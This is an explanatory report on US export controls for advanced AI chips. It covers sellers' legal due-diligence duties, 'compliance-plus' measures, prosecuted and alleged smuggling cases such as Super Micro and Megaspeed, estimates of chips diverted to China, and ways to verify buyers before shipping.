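# Compliance-plus due diligence by AI chip exporters: the measures and how regulators could verify them

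## What does the law require of AI chip sellers, and what does "compliance-plus" add?

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, mainly to keep them out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the restrictions, which are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS has few people to watch where chips go. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that the agency had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia and a 2024 enforcement budget of $55 million. BIS therefore depends largely on the companies that sell the chips to know their buyers, notice signs of smuggling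 and turn away suspicious orders.

"Compliance-plus" means due diligence by a seller beyond what export law plainly requires. How much counts as compliance-plus depends on where the legal minimum ends, and people disagree about that. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Both statements can be true because of how the rules define a seller's duties.

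### Which chips, and which buyers

BIS first controlled advanced AI chips in October 2022 and has revised the rules several times since. The EAR sort goods by classification number, and the most important one for AI chips is 3A090. *The Silicon Curtain* (Rapa, 2024) explains that 3A090 covers chips based on two measures. Total processing performance is how much computation a chip can do, and performance density is that figure divided by the chip's silicon area. Related classification numbers cover computers and servers that contain these chips. Nvidia's A800 and H800 fell below the original limits, so the company could legally sell them to China until BIS tightened the limits in October 2023.

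The so-called ban is formally a licence requirement. A seller needs permission from BIS to send these chips to countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6 (BIS, *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). China is in D:5. BIS has also extended the controls to deal with Chinese companies operating abroad, which is why it wants sellers to find out where a buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered.

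Many sales outside those groups need no licence. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences worldwide, but in May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Mayer Brown's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explained that without the rule, sales to most Gulf states would still need licences, but sales to India and Malaysia would not. This matters for smuggling because when a company in Malaysia orders servers that need no licence, BIS has no application to review before they ship, and the seller's own checks may be the only ones.

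US policy towards China has also changed. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule under which it reviews licence applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Feith notes in a text for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, that the administration's stated policy was still that the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation, should not go to China.

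### How a chip reaches its user

Grunewald and Fist put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at between 80 and 95 percent. They report that Nvidia usually sells its chips to server makers, such as Super Micro and Dell, rather than to the companies that will run them. The server makers typically put eight chips in each server. Some servers go straight to an end user, such as an AI laboratory or a cloud company. Others go to a distributor, which buys in bulk and supplies resellers, and a server may pass through several of these before it reaches a data centre.

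How much each company knows about the buyer depends on the size of the order. The buyer, the server maker and Nvidia often negotiate large purchases together, so Nvidia may know the buyer well even though another company sends the invoice. When a few servers pass through two resellers, Nvidia may know nothing about the end user, and the server maker may know only the name of its distributor.

The EAR cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country to a new user or use. A reseller in Singapore that sends a controlled server to China without a licence therefore breaks US law, although BIS finds it much harder to punish a company with no presence in the United States.

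### The legal minimum

A seller must get a licence where the EAR require one and must avoid prohibited parties. The best-known list of these is BIS's Entity List, which names companies and organisations that a seller may not supply with specified goods without a licence. The Treasury and State Departments keep their own lists, and the government combines them all in a Consolidated Screening List. Sellers check each buyer's name against the lists, usually with software. A smuggler can evade this check by using a new shell company that is not yet on any list. Setting one up online can take only hours or days and a few thousand dollars.

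BIS can also warn a seller about a particular customer. The strongest warning is an "is informed" letter, which formally tells a company that it needs a licence to ship to that customer. BIS also has milder ways to flag a risky party, and in July 2024 it published guidance on what companies should do after such a notice. *BIS Guidance Clarifies Expectations for Exporters Notified of Diversion Risks*, an alert from the law firm Miller & Chevalier, describes this guidance.

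The remaining duties depend on what the seller knows. BIS sets them out in its "know your customer" (KYC) guidance, a supplement to the EAR. The seller first looks for red flags, which are facts about a transaction that suggest diversion, such as a product that does not fit the buyer's line of business, a buyer that declines routine installation, or a freight forwarder as the final destination. If the information that reaches the seller contains no red flags, there is "no affirmative duty upon exporters to inquire, verify, or otherwise 'go behind'" what the buyer has told them.

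A red flag gives the seller a duty to ask about the end use, the end user and the final country, and then to reassess all the information in light of the answers. If the answers explain the red flag, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise, the seller should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS and wait. A company cannot avoid this duty by deliberately keeping itself uninformed. BIS calls that "self-blinding", and gives the example of a firm that tells its sales force to steer customers away from discussing where a product will end up. Such a policy usually makes any penalty worse. One employee's knowledge can also count as the company's, so a salesperson who suspects the truth and keeps quiet can make the firm liable.

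### What counts as knowledge

The EAR define "knowledge" more broadly than everyday speech does. The term covers positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur, and also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS may infer that awareness from a person's "conscious disregard" of known facts or "willful avoidance" of facts. This wording has been in the rules since 1996, as a post on NYU's compliance blog points out. It resembles the standard in US foreign bribery law, an area where companies often pay bribes through agents and then plead ignorance.

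The test still concerns the seller's state of mind. In 2004 BIS proposed a version based on what a "reasonable person" would have understood, without the phrase "high probability". Under that test, a seller that honestly missed the signs through carelessness could still have had "knowledge". The older wording remained in place, so a seller that carelessly overlooks something is in a better position than one that notices it and ignores it, though investigators may struggle to tell the two apart.

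Knowledge in this sense is not enough to make a violation a crime. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the controls, the violation must be wilful, which broadly means that the person knew the conduct was unlawful and went ahead. Civil penalties require much less. Grunewald and Fist write that BIS can impose them without evidence that a company positively knew of a violation, and that wilfulness, negligence and concealment are among the factors it considers. In 2023, BIS imposed a $300 million penalty on Seagate for selling hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei.

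Suppose a server maker receives an order for 100 servers from a six-month-old company with no website, and the servers later turn up in China. If the server maker investigated, received a convincing explanation and kept the paperwork, it did what the KYC guidance calls for. If it noticed these warning signs and shipped anyway, BIS can bring a civil case, arguing that it was aware of a high probability of diversion. If a sales manager knew the servers were bound for China and helped disguise this, prosecutors can bring a criminal case.

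BIS has reportedly been reluctant to use the middle option. In December 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee urged it to charge companies with "knowing" violations when they fail to investigate red flags and diversion follows. There are signs that BIS has changed its approach since then. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a BIS settlement that rested on what an exporter had "reason to know", including its awareness of a high probability, and treats this as an escalation in how BIS uses an existing definition.

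### Where "compliance-plus" came from

The phrase "compliance-plus" entered this debate through concern about Russia's use of Western chips. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, investigators kept finding these chips in Russian weapons, and in September 2024 staff of the same Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations criticized chip makers' own conduct in *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia’s War in Ukraine*. A month later the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US chip makers' trade body, published a post by Mary Thornton, *The Critical Effort to Combat Illicit Chip Diversion*, that reads as the industry's reply. Thornton wrote that the problem was about more than the letter of the law and that member companies were using "compliance-plus" tactics against it.

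Grunewald and Fist carried the term over to AI chips in June 2025. They drew six measures from the SIA's post:

1. Run software that automatically scans for signs of smuggling, such as unauthorised resale online.
2. Verify customers' addresses.
3. Forbid customers, by contract, to resell the chips.
4. Ask customers for more information about how and where they intend to use the chips.
5. Audit distributors' sales data and practices regularly.
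6. Give employees a way to report smuggling anonymously.

The SIA's own account is a little wider. Thornton also mentions companies that share information with one another and with the authorities, and companies that stop shipping to brokers and resellers whose behaviour worries them, even when those firms are on no government list. For example, Nvidia told the *Financial Times* that in June 2025 it blocked sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that was neither on the Entity List nor the subject of an "is informed" letter. Nvidia calls the block voluntary, but Gioino (2026) points out in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that Commerce Department investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records the month before, so the block followed a fairly strong hint even if it was legally voluntary.

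Differences between the Russian and Chinese problems affect how well the list transfers. The SIA was writing about an industry that shipped over 3 trillion chips between 2021 and 2023, many of them cheap, old designs that can sit in a warehouse for decades. Some of the chips in Russian weapons left the factory long before the war, and no check on today's customers could have stopped them. AI chips are few and expensive by comparison. One smuggling deal that Grunewald and Fist cite covered about 2,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips for $120 million, or about $50,000 each. At that price, a seller can afford to check each order closely. Nvidia also launched the H100 after the controls took effect, so an H100 in China can't be old stock from before the ban.

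However, the list comes from a trade association defending its members. The SIA does not say which companies use each measure or how much diversion any measure has stopped. Grunewald and Fist thought the six measures helpful but unlikely to reduce smuggling dramatically, because most of it probably happens after distributors have sold the chips. They wanted a robust due diligence process for every substantial purchase of controlled chips, with server makers and distributors required to do the same. They also wanted Nvidia and other exporters to give BIS detailed plans in confidence, and BIS to verify periodically that the companies were carrying them out. Their paper treats checks on a chip's location after delivery as a separate recommendation, but these also count as compliance-plus because they go beyond the legal minimum.

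### How the May 2025 guidance blurred the line

The boundary between what the law requires and "compliance-plus" had already shifted by the time the CNAS paper appeared. On 13 May 2025, as it announced the end of the worldwide licensing rule, BIS published guidance on the diversion of AI chips. The guidance is not a regulation and creates no new offence, but it describes a long list of steps in language of varying strength.

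| Step | How BIS describes it | If the seller skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Get a licence where the EAR call for one | Required | The sale is a violation |
| Look into a red flag | A duty | BIS can treat the silence as evidence of knowledge |
| Check a new customer's ownership and age, and seek a signed end-user certification | Something companies "should" do | No violation in itself |
| Visit the data centre, or send an independent auditor | A "best practice" | No violation in itself |
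| Ask who the next customer is, and have the buyer pass the EAR's terms down the chain | Something BIS "encourages" sellers to consider | No violation in itself, but a buyer's refusal to attest may be a red flag |
| Scan the web for resale, ban resale, audit distributors, run an anonymous hotline | Absent from the guidance | No violation in itself |

The guidance also adds eleven red flags specific to AI chips, among them an unknown installation address and a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling. These may matter more than the recommended steps because they bear on the knowledge standard. A seller must resolve red flags, and Mayer Brown warned that ignoring one may be evidence that the seller had "reason to know" of a violation. BIS can therefore widen what a prudent seller has to investigate by publishing a new red flag, without amending any regulation.

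The optional questions work in a similar way. No rule obliges a seller to send its customers every item on BIS's suggested form. Once it does, a refusal or a phone number from the wrong country becomes information in the seller's hands, and the duty to inquire follows. (Whether this gives companies a reason to ask less is a question for a later section.)

Law firms use both "expectations" and "requirements" for the due diligence steps that BIS recommends. Mayer Brown's note has "expectations" in its title and "heightened global due diligence requirements" in its first sentence, while Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* uses "diligence expectations". "Expectation" seems the better term, since BIS cannot penalise a seller merely for skipping a recommended step, but can cite the omission if the chips are diverted. On that view, two of the six compliance-plus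 measures, address checks and questions about use, were already partly expected of AI chip sellers when Grunewald and Fist listed them. The other four, web scans, resale bans, distributor audits and anonymous hotlines, went beyond what was expected.

### Must a seller ask where the chips end up?

The argument over Nvidia in late 2026 rests on two readings of the legal minimum. On the narrow reading, a seller is responsible only for its direct customers, and only for what it actually believed about them. Huang took this position in his prepared statement to House lawmakers on 1 December, stating that Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them to China or would do so. The KYC guidance partly supports this reading, since it lets a seller that sees no red flags rely on what its customer says.

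Geraghty (2026) argues in *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips*, an opinion piece in *National Review*, that the law already demands more. He says companies "cannot sell to just anyone and shrug" when their products are diverted, and must ask questions, verify the answers and refuse suspicious transactions.

Geraghty describes a general obligation, but under the KYC guidance it applies only when there is a red flag. Huang's word "believed" is narrower than the EAR's definition of knowledge, which also covers a seller that was aware of a high probability of diversion or deliberately avoided the facts. A red flag creates a duty to inquire even if BIS never sends a formal warning.

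For AI chips, the broad reading is stronger at the point of sale. One of the red flags in the BIS guidance is an order whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain. BIS's example is a distributor that orders chip-making equipment it could never use itself, but BIS adds that the concern applies especially to goods whose seller would typically know the end user, and it lists advanced computing items among them. Nvidia's part in negotiating large orders suggests that it often would know. In May 2025, BIS added an unknown installation address as a red flag. Given both red flags, a seller that ships a large batch of servers to a distributor without asking who will run them is taking a real legal risk.

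The broad reading is weaker after the sale. A seller may ship if the buyer answers its questions plausibly and it has no reason to doubt the answers. If it later learns that the chips were diverted, it risks committing a violation itself by knowingly servicing or upgrading them. But the KYC guidance contains no general duty to check whether the servers are still where the buyer said they would be.

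## How do restricted chips get past the checks sellers already make?

In most known cases, the sale looked lawful. A company outside China ordered the chips, signed whatever the seller required and took delivery, and the chips then went on to China. The sellers' checks failed at different points, and in one case they worked. Nobody has counted the chips that reached China this way, so estimates of the scale rely on court papers, news reports and a good deal of guesswork.

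### How many chips reach China

The most detailed estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI. Epoch thinks smugglers had moved a median of about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a chip that does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast counts as two. The median would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's. The estimate covers only chips physically inside China. Chinese companies also rent chips in data centres elsewhere, which US rules generally permit.

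Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. One starts where chips leave the legal supply chain. The researchers added up the chips in allegations from 2024 and 2025 in indictments and news reports, leaving out attempts known to have failed, and got about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for schemes nobody has noticed. The resulting median was about 530,000.

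The other calculation starts from the grey market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. The researchers multiplied the number of dealers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each handles in a year (about 200 to 12,000). After allowing for buyers who bypass dealers, they got a median estimate of about 700,000 chips.

The two results are fairly close, but they are not independent because both draw on some of the same reported deals. Epoch AI then averaged them, which narrowed the range without adding evidence.

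The biggest unknown is what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 percent, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible, though a note to the estimate gives the upper end as 60 percent. If 200,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged total reached China, the true figure would be 250,000 if investigators and journalists find 80 percent of all smuggling, and 2 million if they find 10 percent.

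Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the list of allegations, and no court has established the quantity in either case. By comparison, Epoch AI's count of 1,776 H100s for a company called Hao Global is based on a plea deal.

Grunewald and Fist, the CNAS researchers, had earlier estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI, which borrowed much of its dealer model from them, has a higher median for that year, 169,000 chips. It estimates that the flow grew to about 280,000 chips in 2025. The computing power smuggled roughly tripled, because smugglers had begun to handle Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. US policy may also have contributed to the increase. In April 2025 the Commerce Department restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for legal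 sale in China, which gave Chinese buyers more reason to turn to smugglers.

### Super Micro and the customer its co-founder vouched for

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men with conspiring to send Super Micro's servers to China: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice president of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang directed executives at a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers that were really for customers in China. Company-1 claimed to be the end user, took delivery and sent the servers on.

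The $2.5 billion figure that news reports usually give for this smuggling case is the value of everything Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025, whether or not it went to China. Prosecutors specify an amount diverted only for a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China. They also allege that most of what Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction ended up there. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth was diverted.

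Super Micro's internal approval process called for evidence that Company-1 would use the servers itself, and Super Micro audited Company-1 three times. Prosecutors say the conspirators responded with false records, including false leases, and set out thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, where the real ones should have been. They allegedly used the dummies for a Super Micro audit in August 2025 and later reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection.

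If the allegations are true, the compliance team was relying on people who were part of the scheme. The customer's executives were lying to the team, and so was one of the company's own founders, whose job was to bring in business. Calling the customer to check the order would not have exposed the scheme, because Company-1 was a real firm and would have confirmed the order.

The August audit also came about three months after the $510 million worth of servers had gone, so an auditor who spotted the replicas could have stopped only later orders.

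The Department of Justice did not explain in its announcement what first raised suspicion. The evidence it describes is mostly encrypted messages between the participants and warehouse surveillance footage. Epoch AI notes that BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 long before the charges became public, so other cases may be at a similar stage now.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial has reportedly moved to March 2027, though the only source for the date is Patel (2026), *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. Chang remains a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it says its current senior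 leaders did not know about the scheme. It could still be civilly liable, because BIS can treat one employee's knowledge as the company's.

Liaw may not have been the only insider. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over illegal server exports to China and accused them of helping to forge documents. The nine include two Super Micro employees and a senior manager at Nvidia, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). If people at both the server maker and the chip designer's local office profit from a sale, the designer can't rely on either to check it properly.

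The case also undercuts a reassurance Jensen Huang gave in May 2025, which two senators quoted back in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website. Huang said there was no evidence of any diversion and that nobody would be hiding a Grace Blackwell system in a backpack, because it weighs nearly two tons. But Company-1 allegedly used an ordinary shipping and logistics company, which could handle the weight. Prosecutors say the $510 million worth of servers left for China over a period of weeks that ended at about the time Huang spoke.

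### End users that exist only on paper

Smugglers sometimes name a customer without any company's cooperation. US prosecutors describe one sale of 205 H100s in which the declared end user, a company in Singapore, was not at its stated address. The seller had relied on a declaration, and screening the company's name against government lists would probably not have revealed the false address.

A larger order failed because someone checked more than the paperwork. In October 2023 a Georgia man, Tommy Shad English, ordered 750 servers from Super Micro for about $170 million, claiming to act for a company in Thailand. Six hundred of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not bound for China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order. This account comes from criminal complaints summarized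 in the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

As Super Micro prepared a compliance review of the order, English asked it to copy two associates, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, on the emails. Super Micro replied that Zheng's company was in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. Nvidia then did its own review in February 2024. Its staff in Thailand asked the named customer about the order but could not verify that it was the end user, and the sale did not go through. In April, English tried to order another 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company, again with a signed certificate, but that order also failed.

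After prosecutors brought the case in March 2026, an Nvidia spokesperson said it "shows that our due diligence process works well", according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. That seems right for this order, though the signed certificates contributed only evidence for the prosecutors. The process worked because an employee noticed who was missing from an email and someone in the right country asked the supposed customer a question. Super Micro had accepted a large deposit before either happened, and the same man was later able to place a second order under another company's name.

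Asking the named customer to confirm an order can expose smugglers who have invented a customer or used a real company's name without its consent, but the Company-1 case shows that it does not work when the customer is a willing participant. A smuggler who learned from the Thai failure would look for a company prepared to answer the phone and confirm the order. English, Zheng and Kelly are presumed innocent, and the complaints remain allegations.

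### Chips installed for an inspection

A site visit is harder to get past than a certificate requirement, but it shows only what is there on the day. Grunewald and Fist cite a $120 million deal for about 2,400 H100s, which a broker who calls himself William arranged for a Chinese electrical appliance company. The deal was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff. The buyer reportedly installed the chips for the inspection and moved them elsewhere afterwards.

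According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, the inspectors wanted to make sure that the costly equipment "was properly installed", which seems closer to customer service than export enforcement. An inspector checking cables and cooling will find that the servers are real, switched on and well installed, and will have no particular reason to return a month later. Unlike the fake machines displayed in the Company-1 case, these were apparently genuine, so even a check of every serial number would have found nothing wrong.

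This account is public because the broker talked to journalists. The broker has never been cross-examined about it and may have exaggerated to win business. Epoch AI includes all 2,400 chips in its list of allegations and then applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting.

### Megaspeed

The largest disputed case is Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that Nvidia stopped supplying in June 2025. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia catalogued hardware equivalent to about 86,000 chips across Megaspeed's sites, leaving a difference of about 50,000 chips, most of them apparently Blackwells.

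The shortfall does not prove that Megaspeed diverted chips. Some may have been in storage, on their way to a data centre or at a site Nvidia had not visited, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted. But the count showed that 50,000 chips were unaccounted for, which a certificate could not have shown.

Huang told lawmakers in early December 2026 that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and promised to "get to the bottom" of whether it had. He has also acknowledged an affair with a former head of Megaspeed, which makes Nvidia's assurances about this customer less persuasive. The Attorney General, Todd Blanche, said that the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang broke the law. These statements appear in Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which draws on the indictment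 and Associated Press reports. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is conducting an internal inquiry.

Senators from both parties had been asking about Megaspeed for more than a year. In October 2025 the Republican Tom Cotton called on the Commerce Department to investigate the company, which he described as a spin-off of a cloud company owned by the Chinese government (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to Lutnick*, 2025). The following June, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Nvidia's general counsel and the head of its audit committee (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She cited press reports about Megaspeed and the Super Micro indictment, and asked whether the audit committee had reviewed how Nvidia vets customers and monitors its products after sale, and what evidence supported Nvidia's claims that there was no diversion.

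The US government did not act publicly until late 2026. In November it confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). On 23 November BIS moved to add the company and six others in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, as *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reported.

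On 8 December, prosecutors added a new defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the Super Micro case and alleged that he and the others had diverted servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers (Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026)). Shao allegedly financed the servers, coordinated their shipment and used companies he controlled to hide who the servers were for. He is a fugitive and faces a combined maximum of 30 years in prison (Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026)). The indictment charges three individuals, but not Megaspeed itself.

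The new indictment describes a seller's check that worked until an insider allegedly got around it. Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in about late February 2025. According to prosecutors, Sun told Liaw that Super Micro did not sell to Megaspeed because the firm could not clear its checks. Liaw then allegedly had Sun order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and texted that Megaspeed was the real buyer (Inquisitr). At eight chips per server, that would be over 8,000 chips. The hold applied only to Megaspeed's name, so it did not cover an order placed under another company's name.

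Nvidia decided to stop selling four months after Super Micro's hold, and the Entity List proposal came seventeen months after that. Throughout that period, a seller that screened buyers only against government lists would have found nothing on Megaspeed. The SIA lists information sharing between companies as a compliance-plus tactic. It might have helped here, since other sellers would want to know that a large server maker had placed a hold.

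Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that Megaspeed and Company-1 were different companies, though both were Southeast Asian buyers of Nvidia hardware and the same defendants now link them. It also concluded that Megaspeed bought from Nvidia and a server maker called Aivres. The December indictment suggests that Megaspeed also sought Super Micro servers through intermediaries. If any arrived that way, they may be missing from the 136,000.

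### The failed checks compared

| Case | Check the seller relied on | Why it failed, or held | What exposed the scheme | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers sold to Company-1 | End-user documents and company audits | Insiders and the buyer allegedly supplied false papers and replica servers | Messages and camera footage; initial trigger not public | Sun has pleaded guilty, Liaw denies the charges, Chang is a fugitive |
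| Super Micro servers for Megaspeed | Compliance hold on Megaspeed | Liaw allegedly arranged an order in another company's name | Texts among the participants | Allegation; Shao is a fugitive |
| 205 H100s for Singapore | Declared end user | The company was not at its stated address | The address itself | Prosecutors' account |
| $170 million order for Thailand | Signed certificate, then direct contact with the customer | The certificate was allegedly false; direct contact stopped the sale | An odd email thread and Nvidia's questions in Thailand | Criminal complaints; the sale never went through |
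| 2,400 H100s, $120 million | Nvidia site inspection | The chips were reportedly there only for the visit | A broker who spoke to journalists | Journalism |
| Megaspeed's data centres | Nvidia's count of installed hardware | The count was about 50,000 chips below imports, for reasons still in dispute | Reporters compared the two figures; investigators had already asked for sales records | Company denies wrongdoing; criminal investigation continues |

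Company audits and site inspections are a stronger check than the table might suggest. Smugglers paid to build thousands of replicas, or to install 2,400 real chips, because they expected someone to look, whereas a certificate requires only a signature. But customers could prepare for the inspections, and nobody checked afterwards whether the machines had stayed.

### What prosecuted cases cannot show

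The cases that reach an American court are a skewed sample of smuggling, because US prosecutors need a connection to the United States, such as an American seller or executive, and a defendant within reach. Liaw lives in California, and agents arrested Sun there. If foreign resellers move servers from a foreign distributor's stock and nobody involved enters the United States, there may never be an indictment. Other governments cover part of this gap, although China, where the chips end up, has little reason to help. Besides the Taiwanese case, Singapore raided more than 20 locations in early 2025 and charged three people with falsifying paperwork for Nvidia chips, according to a March 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton.

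Prosecuted smugglers are probably also more careless than the rest. Liaw allegedly thanked Shao by text for "bringing big business". Zheng allegedly warned Kelly to leave China out of a sales message, then assured him in writing that nobody could use their conversation as evidence. English allegedly boasted in a group chat that he had faked company details weeks earlier. People who write less down are harder to convict and may never attract attention. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, has also said that the smuggling his agency catches may be "just the tip of the iceberg" (quoted in the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's letter).

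These cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often each check fails. If most prosecutions involve replica servers and false certificates, that may only be because these leave good evidence. Small shipments that passed through several resellers barely appear in the table, though reporters in 2024 found dozens of dealers in China, many selling small quantities.

Sellers also rarely publicize the orders they refuse. Nvidia spoke about the Thai order only after prosecutors had described it, more than two years later. If sellers quietly refuse many such orders, the existing checks prevent more diversion than the court record suggests. But a smuggler refused by one seller can try another, so some of those orders may have succeeded elsewhere.

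The cases are also old by the time they become public. English placed the Thai order in October 2023, and Company-1's purchases began in 2024, both before BIS issued its May 2025 guidance on AI chips. These prosecutions provide plenty of evidence about how sellers' checks worked then, but very little about whether the newer red flags have improved them.

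## How can a seller check a buyer before shipping?

Most standard checks rely on what the buyer tells the seller. The seller collects a business licence, an address, a description of the intended use and a signature, then looks for inconsistencies and screens the names against government lists. Bloomberg Law's *Export Controls ‘Loopholes’ Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance* (2024) calls this "form-based" diligence and warns that it is only as good as the information the buyer provides. Each check is stronger when the seller seeks confirmation from a source the buyer does not control, such as a company registry, a landlord, an electricity supplier or the company named as the end user.

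*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS interim rule that took effect on 19 November, requires sellers to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. BIS will therefore review many Southeast Asian orders before they ship, but it will still depend heavily on what the seller has found out about the buyer.

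### Does the company exist and do business?

A copy of a business licence, which BIS suggests requesting from new customers, shows only that someone registered a company, and a website shows even less. According to Grunewald and Fist, the broker in the $120 million deal for 2,400 H100s helped the Chinese buyer set up a shell company in Malaysia with a website and an email address.

A seller learns more by ordering the buyer's file directly from the national company registry, which gives the registration date, the directors and, in many countries, the annual accounts. BIS advises sellers to check when a new customer was incorporated, and cites a date after October 2022, when the chip controls began, as an example of a warning sign. An earlier date proves little, since a smuggler can buy a dormant company registered years ago. Accounts, customs records and calls to a few of the company's existing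 customers can show whether it really trades.

Three of the red flags in the May 2025 guidance concern new or fast-growing customers:

- The customer had never received advanced AI chips before October 2022.
- The customer had received some by then, but its purchases have risen significantly since.
- The customer has little or no presence online, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language.

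Almost every company that has bought AI chips in bulk during the current boom, honest or not, fits at least one of the first two red flags. These flags are therefore little use for picking out smugglers, but sellers must still question nearly all their large customers, because a red flag creates a duty to inquire. The website comparison is more selective and takes very little work. For example, a Chinese page might list a head office in Shenzhen that the English page leaves out.

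### Who owns it?

Whether a sale needs a licence can depend on who owns the buyer. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that the licence requirement covers any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company itself operates (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The requirement dates from 2023, but exporters were unsure whether it still applied because BIS had decided not to enforce the Biden-era worldwide rule.

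The standard check is to ask the buyer about its parent company on a form. A more careful seller traces the chain of shareholders through registry records. Suppose a Malaysian buyer belongs to a Singaporean holding company, which belongs to a company in a jurisdiction that keeps shareholders' names private. The seller can confirm for itself that the Singaporean company owns the buyer. To find out who owns the last company, it must ask the buyer for share registers, and perhaps for an outside lawyer or auditor to certify them.

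Tracing a buyer's ownership often ends in uncertainty. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks through public records, examined Megaspeed's corporate structure and found a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. If specialists couldn't settle the question, a compliance team with an order waiting probably can't either. But BIS counts it as a red flag if the seller can't determine where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, or if the buyer refuses to disclose this, so the seller doesn't have to prove Chinese ownership. The buyer must then resolve the doubt if it wants the chips.

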